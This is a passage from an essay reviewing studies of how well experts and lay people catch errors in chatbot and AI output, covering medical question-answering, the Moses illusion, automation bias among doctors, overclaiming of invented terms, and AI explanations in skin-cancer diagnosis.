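The last two columns follow from the recall figures published by Agarwal and colleagues and don't depend on how many answers were faulty. For judges with no bias towards accepting or rejecting answers, they correspond to a d′ of about 2.0 for experts and 1.3 for lay people on HealthQA, 1.2 and 0.6 on MedicationQA, and 0.4 and 0.2 on LiveQA. Lay people's performance on LiveQA is about as poor as people's ability to spot liars.

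Medical training clearly helped on two of the three sets, but on the third, LiveQA, the gap was only eight points. LiveQA questions average 42 words, against seven or eight in the other sets, and come from people describing their own situation. One airport worker wanted to know when it would be safe to go back to work without exposing hundreds of people a day to shingles. People probably put questions to chatbots in much the same way, so the small gap matters. It could easily be chance, though, because LiveQA supplies about 12% of the collection, which would be some 59 of the 500 pairs.

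The label "expert" is loose in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. They recruited thirty people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and required at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine. Fourteen had an undergraduate medical education and sixteen a graduate one. On a question about shingles or an oxycodone overdose, many of them would have been experts in a related field rather than in the topic itself. Specialists answering only questions in their own specialty might do considerably better.

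The experts also had help from medical reference sites such as UpToDate, BMJ Best Practice and the website of Britain's National Health Service, which they said they used along with their prior knowledge to reach their verdicts. Their scores therefore measure knowledge and search together. Knowing where to look is part of expertise, but the comparison doesn't measure how well the experts would have done from memory.

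The answer key is another weakness. One answer labelled as a hallucination responds to a question about hydrogen peroxide drops in a broken eardrum. It says to be careful because hydrogen peroxide "can damage you", which is vague but hardly false, and an expert might reasonably accept it. Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts' annotations and the intended labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value that high would normally mean agreement on well over 80% of answers. That is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 59% to 81%.

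To create the errors in MedHalu, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer and asked for a plausible wrong one. In one example, it advised waiting at least 24 hours after birth before feeding a baby, which many parents would object to. Real bluffs tend to concern more obscure facts, so MedHalu probably overstates how well people catch them, although asking for plausible errors could have made some harder to catch than usual. The participants also knew they were looking for hallucinations, while ordinary users have no such prompt.

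Research on programming supports some caution about deliberately planted errors. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory course who wrote prompts for a model and then had to fix the code it produced. Some of the code failed without intervention, usually because the prompt was unclear or the model got the logic wrong. When the code was correct, the researchers' system inserted a subtle bug. Students more often edited the code directly when the bug was planted, and their next attempt was more likely to work. When the failure was natural, they more often rewrote the prompt. The platform showed students which tests had failed, so the study measures how they responded to errors, not whether they noticed them. Still, it shows that planted and natural errors can call for different skills.

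### Why small errors get through

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, varied the size of the error. In it, 419 American adults without special training rated answers to general-knowledge questions from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). GPT-3.5 had written three versions of each answer: one correct, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. One question was about the colour of the Sun seen from space. The correct answer was white. The answer with the minor fabrication was "a pale violet hue", attributed to the absence of an atmosphere. The answer with the major fabrication was that the Sun is neon green and that the world's space agencies keep its colour a closely guarded secret.

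Each participant saw six answers of each kind, on different questions. They rated the correct answers 3.99 on average, the minor fabrications 3.21 and the major ones 2.43. They identified 53% of the major fabrications as false, but only 29% of the minor ones. The average rating for minor fabrications was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole leaned towards believing them.

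The difference fits the account of precision above. Anyone who has looked at the Sun has some reason to doubt that it is neon green, and a worldwide conspiracy about its colour conflicts with much else that people believe. Ruling out pale violet takes more exact knowledge. A minor fabrication also leaves most of the answer correct, and the true parts may make the false one more credible. In specialist subjects, a slightly wrong dose or a missing exception to a legal rule can do as much damage as an absurd error, and only a reader with exact knowledge has a chance of noticing it.

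Half of the participants saw a notice with each answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information. The notice lowered the average rating of minor fabrications from 3.29 to 3.13 and of major ones from 2.56 to 2.30, while correct answers stayed at about 4.0. These participants did better than the invented user in the earlier table, who became more suspicious of good and bad answers alike, perhaps because the questions were about everyday matters and the notice prompted readers to use knowledge they had. Nahar and colleagues point out that motivation can't improve detection without sufficient ability or prior knowledge.

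When asked why they had judged answers to be hallucinations, 71% of participants mentioned claims that couldn't be verified. That is a reasonable ground for doubt when readers know the subject well enough to expect to recognise a true answer. But lay readers can't verify correct answers about a specialist subject from memory either, so they would reject nearly everything if they applied the same rule there.

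### Technical filler and partial training

Technical-sounding material can also make an explanation seem better without adding anything to it. In the classic experiment, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one merely restated the result, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some readers also saw a phrase attributing the effect to frontal lobe circuitry that brain scans had identified, which did not explain why people misjudge what others know.

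The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, who rated good explanations lower when it was included.

On this evidence, taking a course in the subject wasn't enough protection, but the student data come from a single class of 22. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested one of the explanations on 887 biology and biochemistry students over several years. These students rated the good version higher without the filler (0.83) than with it (0.28), on a scale from −2 to 2. The results varied so much between years that the pattern became stable only after about 400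 students.

The same researchers then ran an online experiment with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience lecturers and professors. Filler raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. According to their fitted model, the effect reached zero at about the level of a natural science degree, and filler lowered ratings above that level. The exact point depends on treating the six levels as equally spaced, but the result suggests that protection increases gradually with expertise and that a degree in a related field provides some.

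Someone can resist filler and still fail to tell a good explanation from an empty one. In the online experiment, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, and there was no statistically significant evidence that experts told them apart better than other people did. Some academics with years of experience gave mere restatements two or three points. Experts in an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues, which Väth and colleagues cite, did much better, rating good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66 on average.

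The effect of filler is modest and may not extend to every kind of jargon. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect of irrelevant neuroscience on lay readers. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* reviews evidence that words alone produce the effect and that adding brain images does not increase it, so it could presumably occur in a chatbot's plain text. But in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce a related effect in three preregistered experiments. They tested whether an explanation becomes more appealing when it includes irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. They suggest that such effects may be weaker than previously thought and may be changing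 over time.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults to rate the quality of two published studies from their abstracts. The participants had master's degrees or doctorates in many different fields and had experience of reading research reports. One study was about food sharing among foragers, the other about job seekers with criminal records. Eriksson picked one abstract at random and added a sentence presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

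| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the meaningless equation (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation raised ratings significantly only in the last two groups. The study included only 16 medical graduates, too few to show whether the equation affected them. Experience of reading research didn't help either, since the equation impressed participants who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

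Both abstracts were social science, so the equation impressed some of the readers whose training was closest to the subject. They could judge the claims about foraging or job applications, but the nonsense was mathematical. A language model's answer can mix subjects in the same way. A lawyer reading a model's account of a patent dispute may be able to check the law but not the chemistry. Partial training helps when it covers the faulty part of the answer, but a reader who recognises the familiar parts as correct may trust the rest too readily.

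Eriksson cautions that people with science degrees may differ from others in ways other than their mathematical training, and he didn't test their skills. Readers could also have caught this bluff without any mathematics by noticing that the added sentence had nothing to do with the rest of the abstract. Many well-educated readers apparently assumed that a formula they couldn't follow must make sense to someone else.

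### Errors that models make unprompted

The natural next test would have experts and lay users judge the same errors, made by a current model without being told to make them. Recent studies in programming, physics and law come close, but each lacks part of this comparison.

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) describes earlier research in which stronger novice programmers could ignore a model's poor suggestions, while the suggestions could lead struggling novices further off course. All were beginners, so even small differences in skill seem to matter. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) cites similar findings from a physics laboratory where students used ChatGPT as a partner. Groups that had a weaker background in physics, or understood less about how language models work, were more likely to accept its answers as true.

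Knowledge also affects what people do when they hesitate. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) had 20 trainee physics teachers attempt a problem about the electric field of a charged rod and then read a solution from ChatGPT or Gemini. Eight had solved the problem fully or in part, and twelve had not. All 20 AI solutions were correct, but nobody accepted one outright after a first reading. Sixteen leaned towards accepting the solution but wanted to check something first. The other four, two from each group, withheld acceptance.

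The two groups gave similar verdicts for different reasons. Students who had solved the problem checked signs, units and the logic of the procedure, while those who hadn't were cautious because they couldn't follow the integrals. If the solution had contained a wrong sign, the first group might have found it, but the second would probably have been just as uneasy as they were about the correct solution. One student who had solved the problem still hesitated because the model used vectors, which was not how the class solved such problems. An unfamiliar method can look like a mistake to someone who knows only one. The study included no wrong solutions, so Suárez and González couldn't measure how often students caught errors. They had also asked students beforehand how they would check a classmate's work, which encouraged caution.

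In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had models write judgments for the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The models sometimes cited statutes that don't exist or real provisions that were irrelevant to the argument, and every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. A lay reader could discover that a statute doesn't exist by searching for it, but would need legal knowledge to recognise that a real provision was irrelevant. The researchers warn that such texts could give non-experts a false sense of legal correctness, which is plausible, but they did not test it with non-experts.

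In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), domain experts tested a question-answering system on research papers, using deliberate strategies such as checking whether it had drawn on the right section. They worried that believable fabrications could mislead readers, particularly the general public, and most preferred the system to admit when it couldn't answer.

Most users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, and 58% of those said poor content was the main sign. These reports include only the errors that people noticed. Another 14% of participants were unsure whether hallucinations had ever affected them, and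 one of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". That is probably the most accurate answer someone can give if they use a model on subjects they don't know.

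## Why experts miss errors in their own field

Experts catch more bluffs than lay users do, but they miss some that contradict things they know. Sometimes they don't think of the relevant fact, and sometimes they have the right answer but give it up because a model recommends another. An invented term can also sound so much like a field's real vocabulary that someone in a related field feels sure they have seen it before.

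### Knowledge that doesn't come to mind

Most people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on it, which began with experiments by Erickson and Mattson in 1981. Erickson and Mattson told participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but participants still answered 52% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong. The figure fell to 27% when the name came first, in a statement that participants had to call true or false. The illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses, so the wrong name has to be related to the right one. The illusion is also stronger when the two names sound alike.

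The usual explanation is that people check whether enough of a sentence fits their memory rather than comparing it word by word, and Moses fits well enough with animals, an ark and the Bible. Reder and Kusbit found evidence in 1991 against another explanation, that people notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. They asked participants either to take every question literally or to ignore small inconsistencies. If people were noticing errors and then overlooking them, ignoring errors would take an extra step and should have been harder, but it was easier.

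Lack of effort doesn't explain much either. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions that each included a "can't say" option. Half the questions were faulty, and the students fell for 49% of those. In two later experiments, participants could win or lose money depending on their answers, but this only slightly reduced how often they fell for faulty questions.

Reading for a rough fit is useful because conversation is full of slips and wrong words. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, argue that listeners would find comprehension enormously difficult if they processed every word exactly. But it also means that people can have knowledge and not use it. In one experiment the paper describes, people read stories and pressed a key whenever they spotted an error, such as a reference to the Atlantic as the largest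 ocean. Some errors were about facts that 70% of people had known in earlier tests, and others were about facts that only 15% had known. Readers caught 35% of the errors about well-known facts and 31% of the errors about obscure ones, and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the error-free sentences. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 0.4 for the well-known facts and 0.3 for the obscure ones. Knowledge that most readers presumably had, such as that the Pacific is the largest ocean, hardly helped them spot errors.

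Experts can miss errors even in their own field, although some psychologists expected them to be immune, so that nobody with biblical training would fall for the Moses question. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, had graduate students in biology and history answer questions from both subjects and watch for errors. One question was "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?" Another asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were after gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own subject and were less likely to repeat them on a later test, but they still missed about a third, according to Marsh and colleagues. They probably hadn't just skipped the wrong words, because the illusion persisted even when the researchers bolded and underlined those words. This emphasis helped experts no more than non-experts.

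More training in biology would hardly have helped, since any graduate student in the subject knows that water contains hydrogen. The question probably drew their attention to the number it asked for, and they read the helium as background. A pharmacist looking for a linezolid dose might read a chatbot's answer the same way. If the answer begins with the false claim "Because the kidneys clear most of the drug", the pharmacist may already be looking for the dose at the end of the sentence. The 1981 result suggests that the claim would be easier to catch in a sentence of its own.

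*Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) proposes that people can have both a correct and an incorrect intuition about the same sentence, and that their response depends on how the two compete. This would explain why expertise helps but isn't enough. Expertise could strengthen the correct intuition, but a closely related wrong word would still be tempting.

Chatbots probably make the problem worse in two ways. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite evidence that the illusion weakens when text is harder to process, and chatbot text is easy to process. A good chatbot also makes few errors, and Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that people caught errors more often when errors were more common. The earlier comparison used a catch rate of 80% for both the heavy guesser and the model that is rarely wrong, but in practice an expert would probably catch a smaller share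 of the better model's errors.

Something like the Moses illusion may have happened at Google. In 2024 the company published a paper introducing Med-Gemini, its family of medical AI models. One example in the paper was a brain scan in which the model had found an old infarct, or area of dead tissue, in the "left basilar ganglia". The brain has basal ganglia and a basilar artery, but no basilar ganglia. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), nobody at Google noticed the error, but a neurologist, Bryan Moore, did. Google called the term a misspelling that the model had learned from its training data, and said that the meaning of the report was unchanged. Other doctors considered the error dangerous, since a stroke in the basal ganglia and one in the basilar artery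 typically need very different treatment. If the reviewers read "basal" where the page had "basilar", they made the same kind of mistake as people who don't notice that a question names Moses instead of Noah. But it isn't known how many of them read that line closely or knew the anatomy well.

People who miss these errors can usually supply the right fact when asked for it directly. An expert could therefore turn an important claim into a question before accepting it. A pharmacist who considers the question "How does the body clear linezolid?" should recall the answer more reliably than one who reads a sentence that assumes the wrong answer.

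### Advice in place of judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of using one's own judgement or checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that tested for this bias in 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

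The doctors had to list possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, choose the likeliest and suggest next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1% respectively.

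These averages cover all six cases, so if the planted errors did not lower scores in the three unaltered ones, the gap in the altered cases must have been twice as large, about 23 points for the full score and 29 for the top diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably lowered the scores of the doctors who read them by even more.

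Calling this automation bias is harder to justify. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu rightly object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A misprint in a textbook would presumably have lowered the doctors' scores too. The trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), shows that both groups had access to ChatGPT-4o. No group worked without AI or received the same errors from a colleague or a book. Comparing flawed with error-free advice can show that bad advice does harm, but not whether doctors trusted the advice because a machine gave it, or whether they would have reached the right diagnosis without it.

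An older experiment compared sources of advice, which this trial did not. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training in reading them. Each doctor received advice on eight cases, accurate in six and inaccurate in two. People wrote all the advice, but some doctors saw it labelled as AI output and others as the opinion of an experienced radiologist.

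Both groups of doctors did much worse when the advice was inaccurate, and the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. This supports the objection, at least for X-rays. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but were no less likely to follow it. They also marked down inaccurate advice much more than the other doctors did, and both groups felt less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. Many doctors apparently sensed a problem but followed the advice anyway.

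Expertise reduced the harm from inaccurate advice. Of the radiologists who received it, 28% got every diagnosis wrong, compared with 42% of the other doctors, and 28% rejected all of it, compared with 17% of the others. But labeling advice as coming from an AI may matter in other circumstances. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which used the same materials but only correct advice, doctors were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI.

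To show that advice displaced a correct judgement, researchers also need to know what the expert would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates for the same images with predictions from a working AI system, which were very accurate for about half of the images and often wrong for the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one method of DNA sequencing requires.

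In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct answer in 38, or 7% of all the estimates. Yet the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

Both results make sense if the experts were averaging. According to a model that Rosbach and colleagues fitted to the data, the final estimate gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Suppose that an expert had said 20%, correctly placing the sample below the line, and the AI said 40%. Ignoring the model's constant term, the new estimate would be

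0.55 × 20% + 0.44 × 40% ≈ 29%,

which is above the line. Averaging two independent estimates is usually sensible, because their errors partly cancel out. But the experts moved towards the AI's figure whether that improved their own or made it worse. Under the countdown the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The experts abandoned correct answers no more often than before, but when they did, their new estimates were further from the truth.

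The 7% is an uncertain measure of automation bias. It understates the risk from a wrong prediction because it includes estimates where the AI was right and so couldn't have misled anyone. But the experts never repeated the task without AI. Someone whose estimate was close to 25% might have crossed that threshold on a second attempt anyway, so chance could account for some of the 38.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's prediction) to 1 (adopting it), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up across four experience bands, from under five years to over fifteen. But as with the warned user in the first table, relying on the AI less doesn't by itself mean being better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

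Doctors like those in the ChatGPT trial may often have had no correct judgement of their own for the model's errors to displace. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a separate trial in Pakistan, in which 58 AI-trained doctors averaged 42.6% without a language model and 71.4% with one. The participants and cases may not be comparable, but 42.6% is far below the 73.3% that Qazi and colleagues found even with errors in half of the cases. A licensed doctor isn't an expert on every illness, so some of these doctors were probably like experts from an adjacent field, who need the model's help and can't tell when it is wrong.

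The model working alone also beat the doctors who used it by 11.5 points, so the doctors must have rejected or overlooked some good advice. Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Telling doctors to be more suspicious could therefore cause as many wrong diagnoses as it prevents. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, so changing the timing of advice may work better.

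### Terms that only sound familiar

People sometimes claim to know things that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people about financial concepts, some of them invented. Those who rated their own financial knowledge highly claimed to know more of the invented concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. Similarly, people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed particularly in biology.

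Warning participants that some concepts were fictitious didn't weaken the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming, which suggests that people were sincerely mistaken rather than trying to impress the researchers. In another experiment, the researchers raised participants' opinion of their own geographical knowledge, and this made them claim familiarity with places that don't exist. Feeling like an expert can therefore cause overclaiming even when the person has learned nothing new.

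Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that real expertise has the opposite effect and that people who knew more about a subject overclaimed less in it. *New article in OBHDP* (2024), by the journal's editors, describes the protection as modest and says the result comes from pooling 17 studies. Knowledge protected people most when they rated their own expertise highly, as people who know a lot about a subject usually do. Their knowledge helps them recognise that an invented term is unfamiliar, even though their confidence makes it feel familiar.

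Atir and colleagues also found that experts' judgments of whether they know something are more automatic than other people's. This saves time when the sense of familiarity is accurate, but it may not be accurate for material they have seen many times. *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* reports a memory experiment in which experts said "I saw this earlier" more often about logos from their own domain, whether or not they had seen them in the experiment. Their memory was equally strong for logos inside and outside the domain (d′ stayed the same), but their bias shifted. The experts already knew so many of the logos in their domain that they couldn't tell where the familiarity came from. With photographs that were new to them, they did better in their own domain than outside it.

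Almost anyone can mistake something they recently came across for something they already knew. Marsh and colleagues describe an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay in which people read a list of words that included "Hickock", Wild Bill's surname. When later asked for Buffalo Bill's surname, which was Cody, they tended to answer "Hickock" and felt sure of it. In another experiment, people picked up false answers from a story. They remembered that the answers were in the story but also thought they had known them before the experiment. An expert who overlooks a chatbot's error today may remember it next month as something learned in their own training, and the next answer that repeats the error would then match what they remember.

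Experts in a neighbouring field are probably the most likely to be fooled by invented terms. Suppose a chatbot recommends adjusting the dose of linezolid, an oxazolidinone antibiotic, by the "renal oxazolidinone index", a term made up for this example. A lay user has no reason to find the phrase familiar. A pharmacist who specialises in infections knows how doctors dose the drug and has a good chance of noticing that they don't use this index. But a vet sees the word "renal" daily, has probably come across "oxazolidinone", and knows other indices of kidney function. The vet also has good reason to feel knowledgeable about drugs and kidneys, but lacks the specific knowledge needed to spot the invention. "Basilar ganglia" could mislead a doctor from another specialty in the same way, because both words appear in real anatomical names.

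No experiment described here compared adjacent experts with specialists and lay people on invented terms. The overclaiming studies also measured whether people said they knew a concept, not whether they believed advice that used it. Still, false familiarity should make people more likely to believe such advice, because it removes a reason to search for the term.

### Which errors more knowledge would prevent

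In all of these cases, readers rely on an impression that is usually a sign of truth, without checking it against what they know. The question about water makes sense apart from one word, the AI's estimate is often good, and most familiar terms are real. Relying on such impressions saves effort and mostly works, so general appeals to be careful achieve little. Paying people barely reduced the Moses illusion, and people who rated themselves as more expert still overclaimed more after a warning.

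More knowledge would help most with false familiarity, but only if it is about the exact subject. A short course in a neighbouring field might even do harm if it raised people's confidence more than their knowledge.

More knowledge would help least against the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a wrong detail in a question. Experts are less prone to it than other people, but the graduate students who overlooked the helium in a question about water already knew what water contains. They needed a reason to recall it, such as being asked directly.

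What helps an expert catch bad advice depends on whether they would have reached the right answer alone. A doctor who couldn't have diagnosed the case would benefit from knowing more medicine. A pathologist who had given the right answer two weeks earlier would benefit more from having that answer available, for instance by writing it down before looking at the AI's prediction.

Under the rule given earlier, experts should defer to a model that is right more often than they are. Experts become more accurate as they learn, but in many subjects models will probably improve faster. Experts who follow the rule will then defer more often and make fewer mistakes overall, but they will also accept more of the model's remaining errors, including some they could have caught.

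## How explanations affect lay users and experts

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. A false reason for bad advice, such as the claim that the kidneys clear most of a linezolid dose, gives a pharmacist a second chance to catch the bluff, but it probably makes the advice more convincing to a lay user.

Orson Xu, who led a recent study of AI-assisted skin diagnosis, said in an interview with Columbia DBMI that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. If Xu is right, explanations should help experts reject wrong answers but make lay users accept more of both right and wrong answers.

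### Lay users judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first, 623 people without medical training studied the usual warning signs of melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. An AI system trained on skin images also judged the photographs, and the researchers chose them so that it was right about ten and wrong about two.

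Some participants saw only the diagnostic AI's verdict and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that could process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnostic AI's verdict and asked it to explain the reasons to a layperson, so it justified wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

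The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when participants who had first answered alone saw the AI's verdict.

| Shown with the AI's verdict | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible diagnoses, so anyone who misdiagnosed an image after seeing a wrong verdict was agreeing with the AI. The written explanations increased agreement by 4.8 points more than a bare verdict did when the AI was right and by 6.5 points more when it was wrong, so they didn't make people more selective about when to follow it.

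The gap between the effects of right and wrong verdicts was 34.5 points with written explanations and 23.2 points with bare verdicts. This 11.3-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but neither the extra gain when the AI was right (p = 0.183) nor the extra loss when it was wrong (p = 0.108) was significant on its own. The experiment is fairly good evidence that written explanations increase deference, but it doesn't establish how much extra harm they do when the AI is wrong.

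Written explanations still produced the largest overall improvement, because the AI was right about ten images in twelve. Compared with a bare verdict, they raised lay users' accuracy by an extra 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by an extra 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, explanations would help lay users more than a bare verdict whenever the AI was right more than 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have good reason to add them, even though they made users more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

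GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often, it treated an ambiguous feature as a clear sign of disease. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation described how the mole's two halves didn't match. Participants had just learned to look for asymmetry and could check the photograph themselves, but they lacked experience of how lopsided a harmless mole can be. Xu and colleagues add that reading about an irregular border may change how people see an ambiguous image.

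Dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants improved significantly more with written explanations than with similar images (by about 9 points) or heat maps (by more than 11 points). When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence matched their accuracy less well with written explanations. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, participants felt more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had explained the verdict.

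### Whether physicians were resilient

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw 12 images of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by zero to two points, whichever kind of explanation they saw, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors, and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall".

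But without the AI, only 11.5% of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct. If their accuracy was similar on the images that the AI got wrong, it could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, about half the drop among lay users who read written explanations.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of deference when there are many possible diagnoses. Suppose a physician sees a Lyme disease rash and types "ringworm". The AI wrongly suggests pityriasis rosea, another skin disease, and the physician switches to that. The physician has adopted the AI's mistake, but the accuracy score doesn't change because the first answer was also wrong. The lay experiment had only two possible diagnoses, so every switch changed the score.

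The physicians didn't copy the AI blindly. With its help, about 33% of their first-choice diagnoses were right, while copying its answer every time would have scored about 80%. The correct diagnosis was in their list of three about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below one of their own. This caution could protect them from the AI's errors, but here it also led them to rank a wrong diagnosis first in many cases.

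In Zewe's article, Xu suggests that clinicians first make their own diagnosis, then use what they have learned to judge the AI's. Physicians may usually work this way, but in this experiment their own diagnosis was usually wrong. Primary care physicians are probably best described as adjacent experts here, since they treat skin complaints but aren't dermatologists. In the trials described earlier, physicians were more often right to begin with, and planted errors did make them less accurate.

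The two experiments aren't directly comparable, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because lay users and physicians did different tasks. Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students is a better test of expertise, because both groups did the same task with help from the same AI. Any difference between them can't come from one group having more possible answers or easier images.

The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they never correctly diagnosed an image that the AI got wrong. After adjusting for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = 0.005). Participants with 10 to 20 years of clinical experience were significantly less deferential than those with one to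 three, but those with more than 20 years were not. This pattern is less regular than Columbia DBMI suggests when it reports that resilience rose directly with clinical experience.

This definition of deference has a serious weakness, because people can meet it without deferring. Take a physician who ignores the AI entirely and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any image correctly. The probability of getting two particular images wrong is

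(1 − 0.115)² ≈ 0.78.

If the AI was wrong about two images, this physician would therefore count as deferential 78% of the time, or 69% if it was wrong about three. A lay participant who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would count as deferential only 9% of the time. The students may have counted as deferential more often simply because they recognised fewer diseases. The comparison removes the difference between the tasks, but it doesn't distinguish people who trusted the AI from people who didn't know the answer.

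The same problem also affects the finding that the most deferential participants were the weakest when working alone. Deferential lay participants scored 65.8% unaided, compared with 72.5% for the others. Weaker participants may well rely on the AI more, but they are also more likely to misdiagnose the images that the AI gets wrong, and that alone is enough to count them as deferential. A clearer measure would be how often people abandoned their own diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

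The physicians' confidence provides some evidence for Xu's account of how experts use explanations. Without AI, their confidence barely correlated with how often they were right (0.08). With written explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49, a significant difference. The physicians may have compared the explanations with what they knew and become more or less sure accordingly. But no one asked them how they had used the explanations, and the 0.49 comes from a small group.

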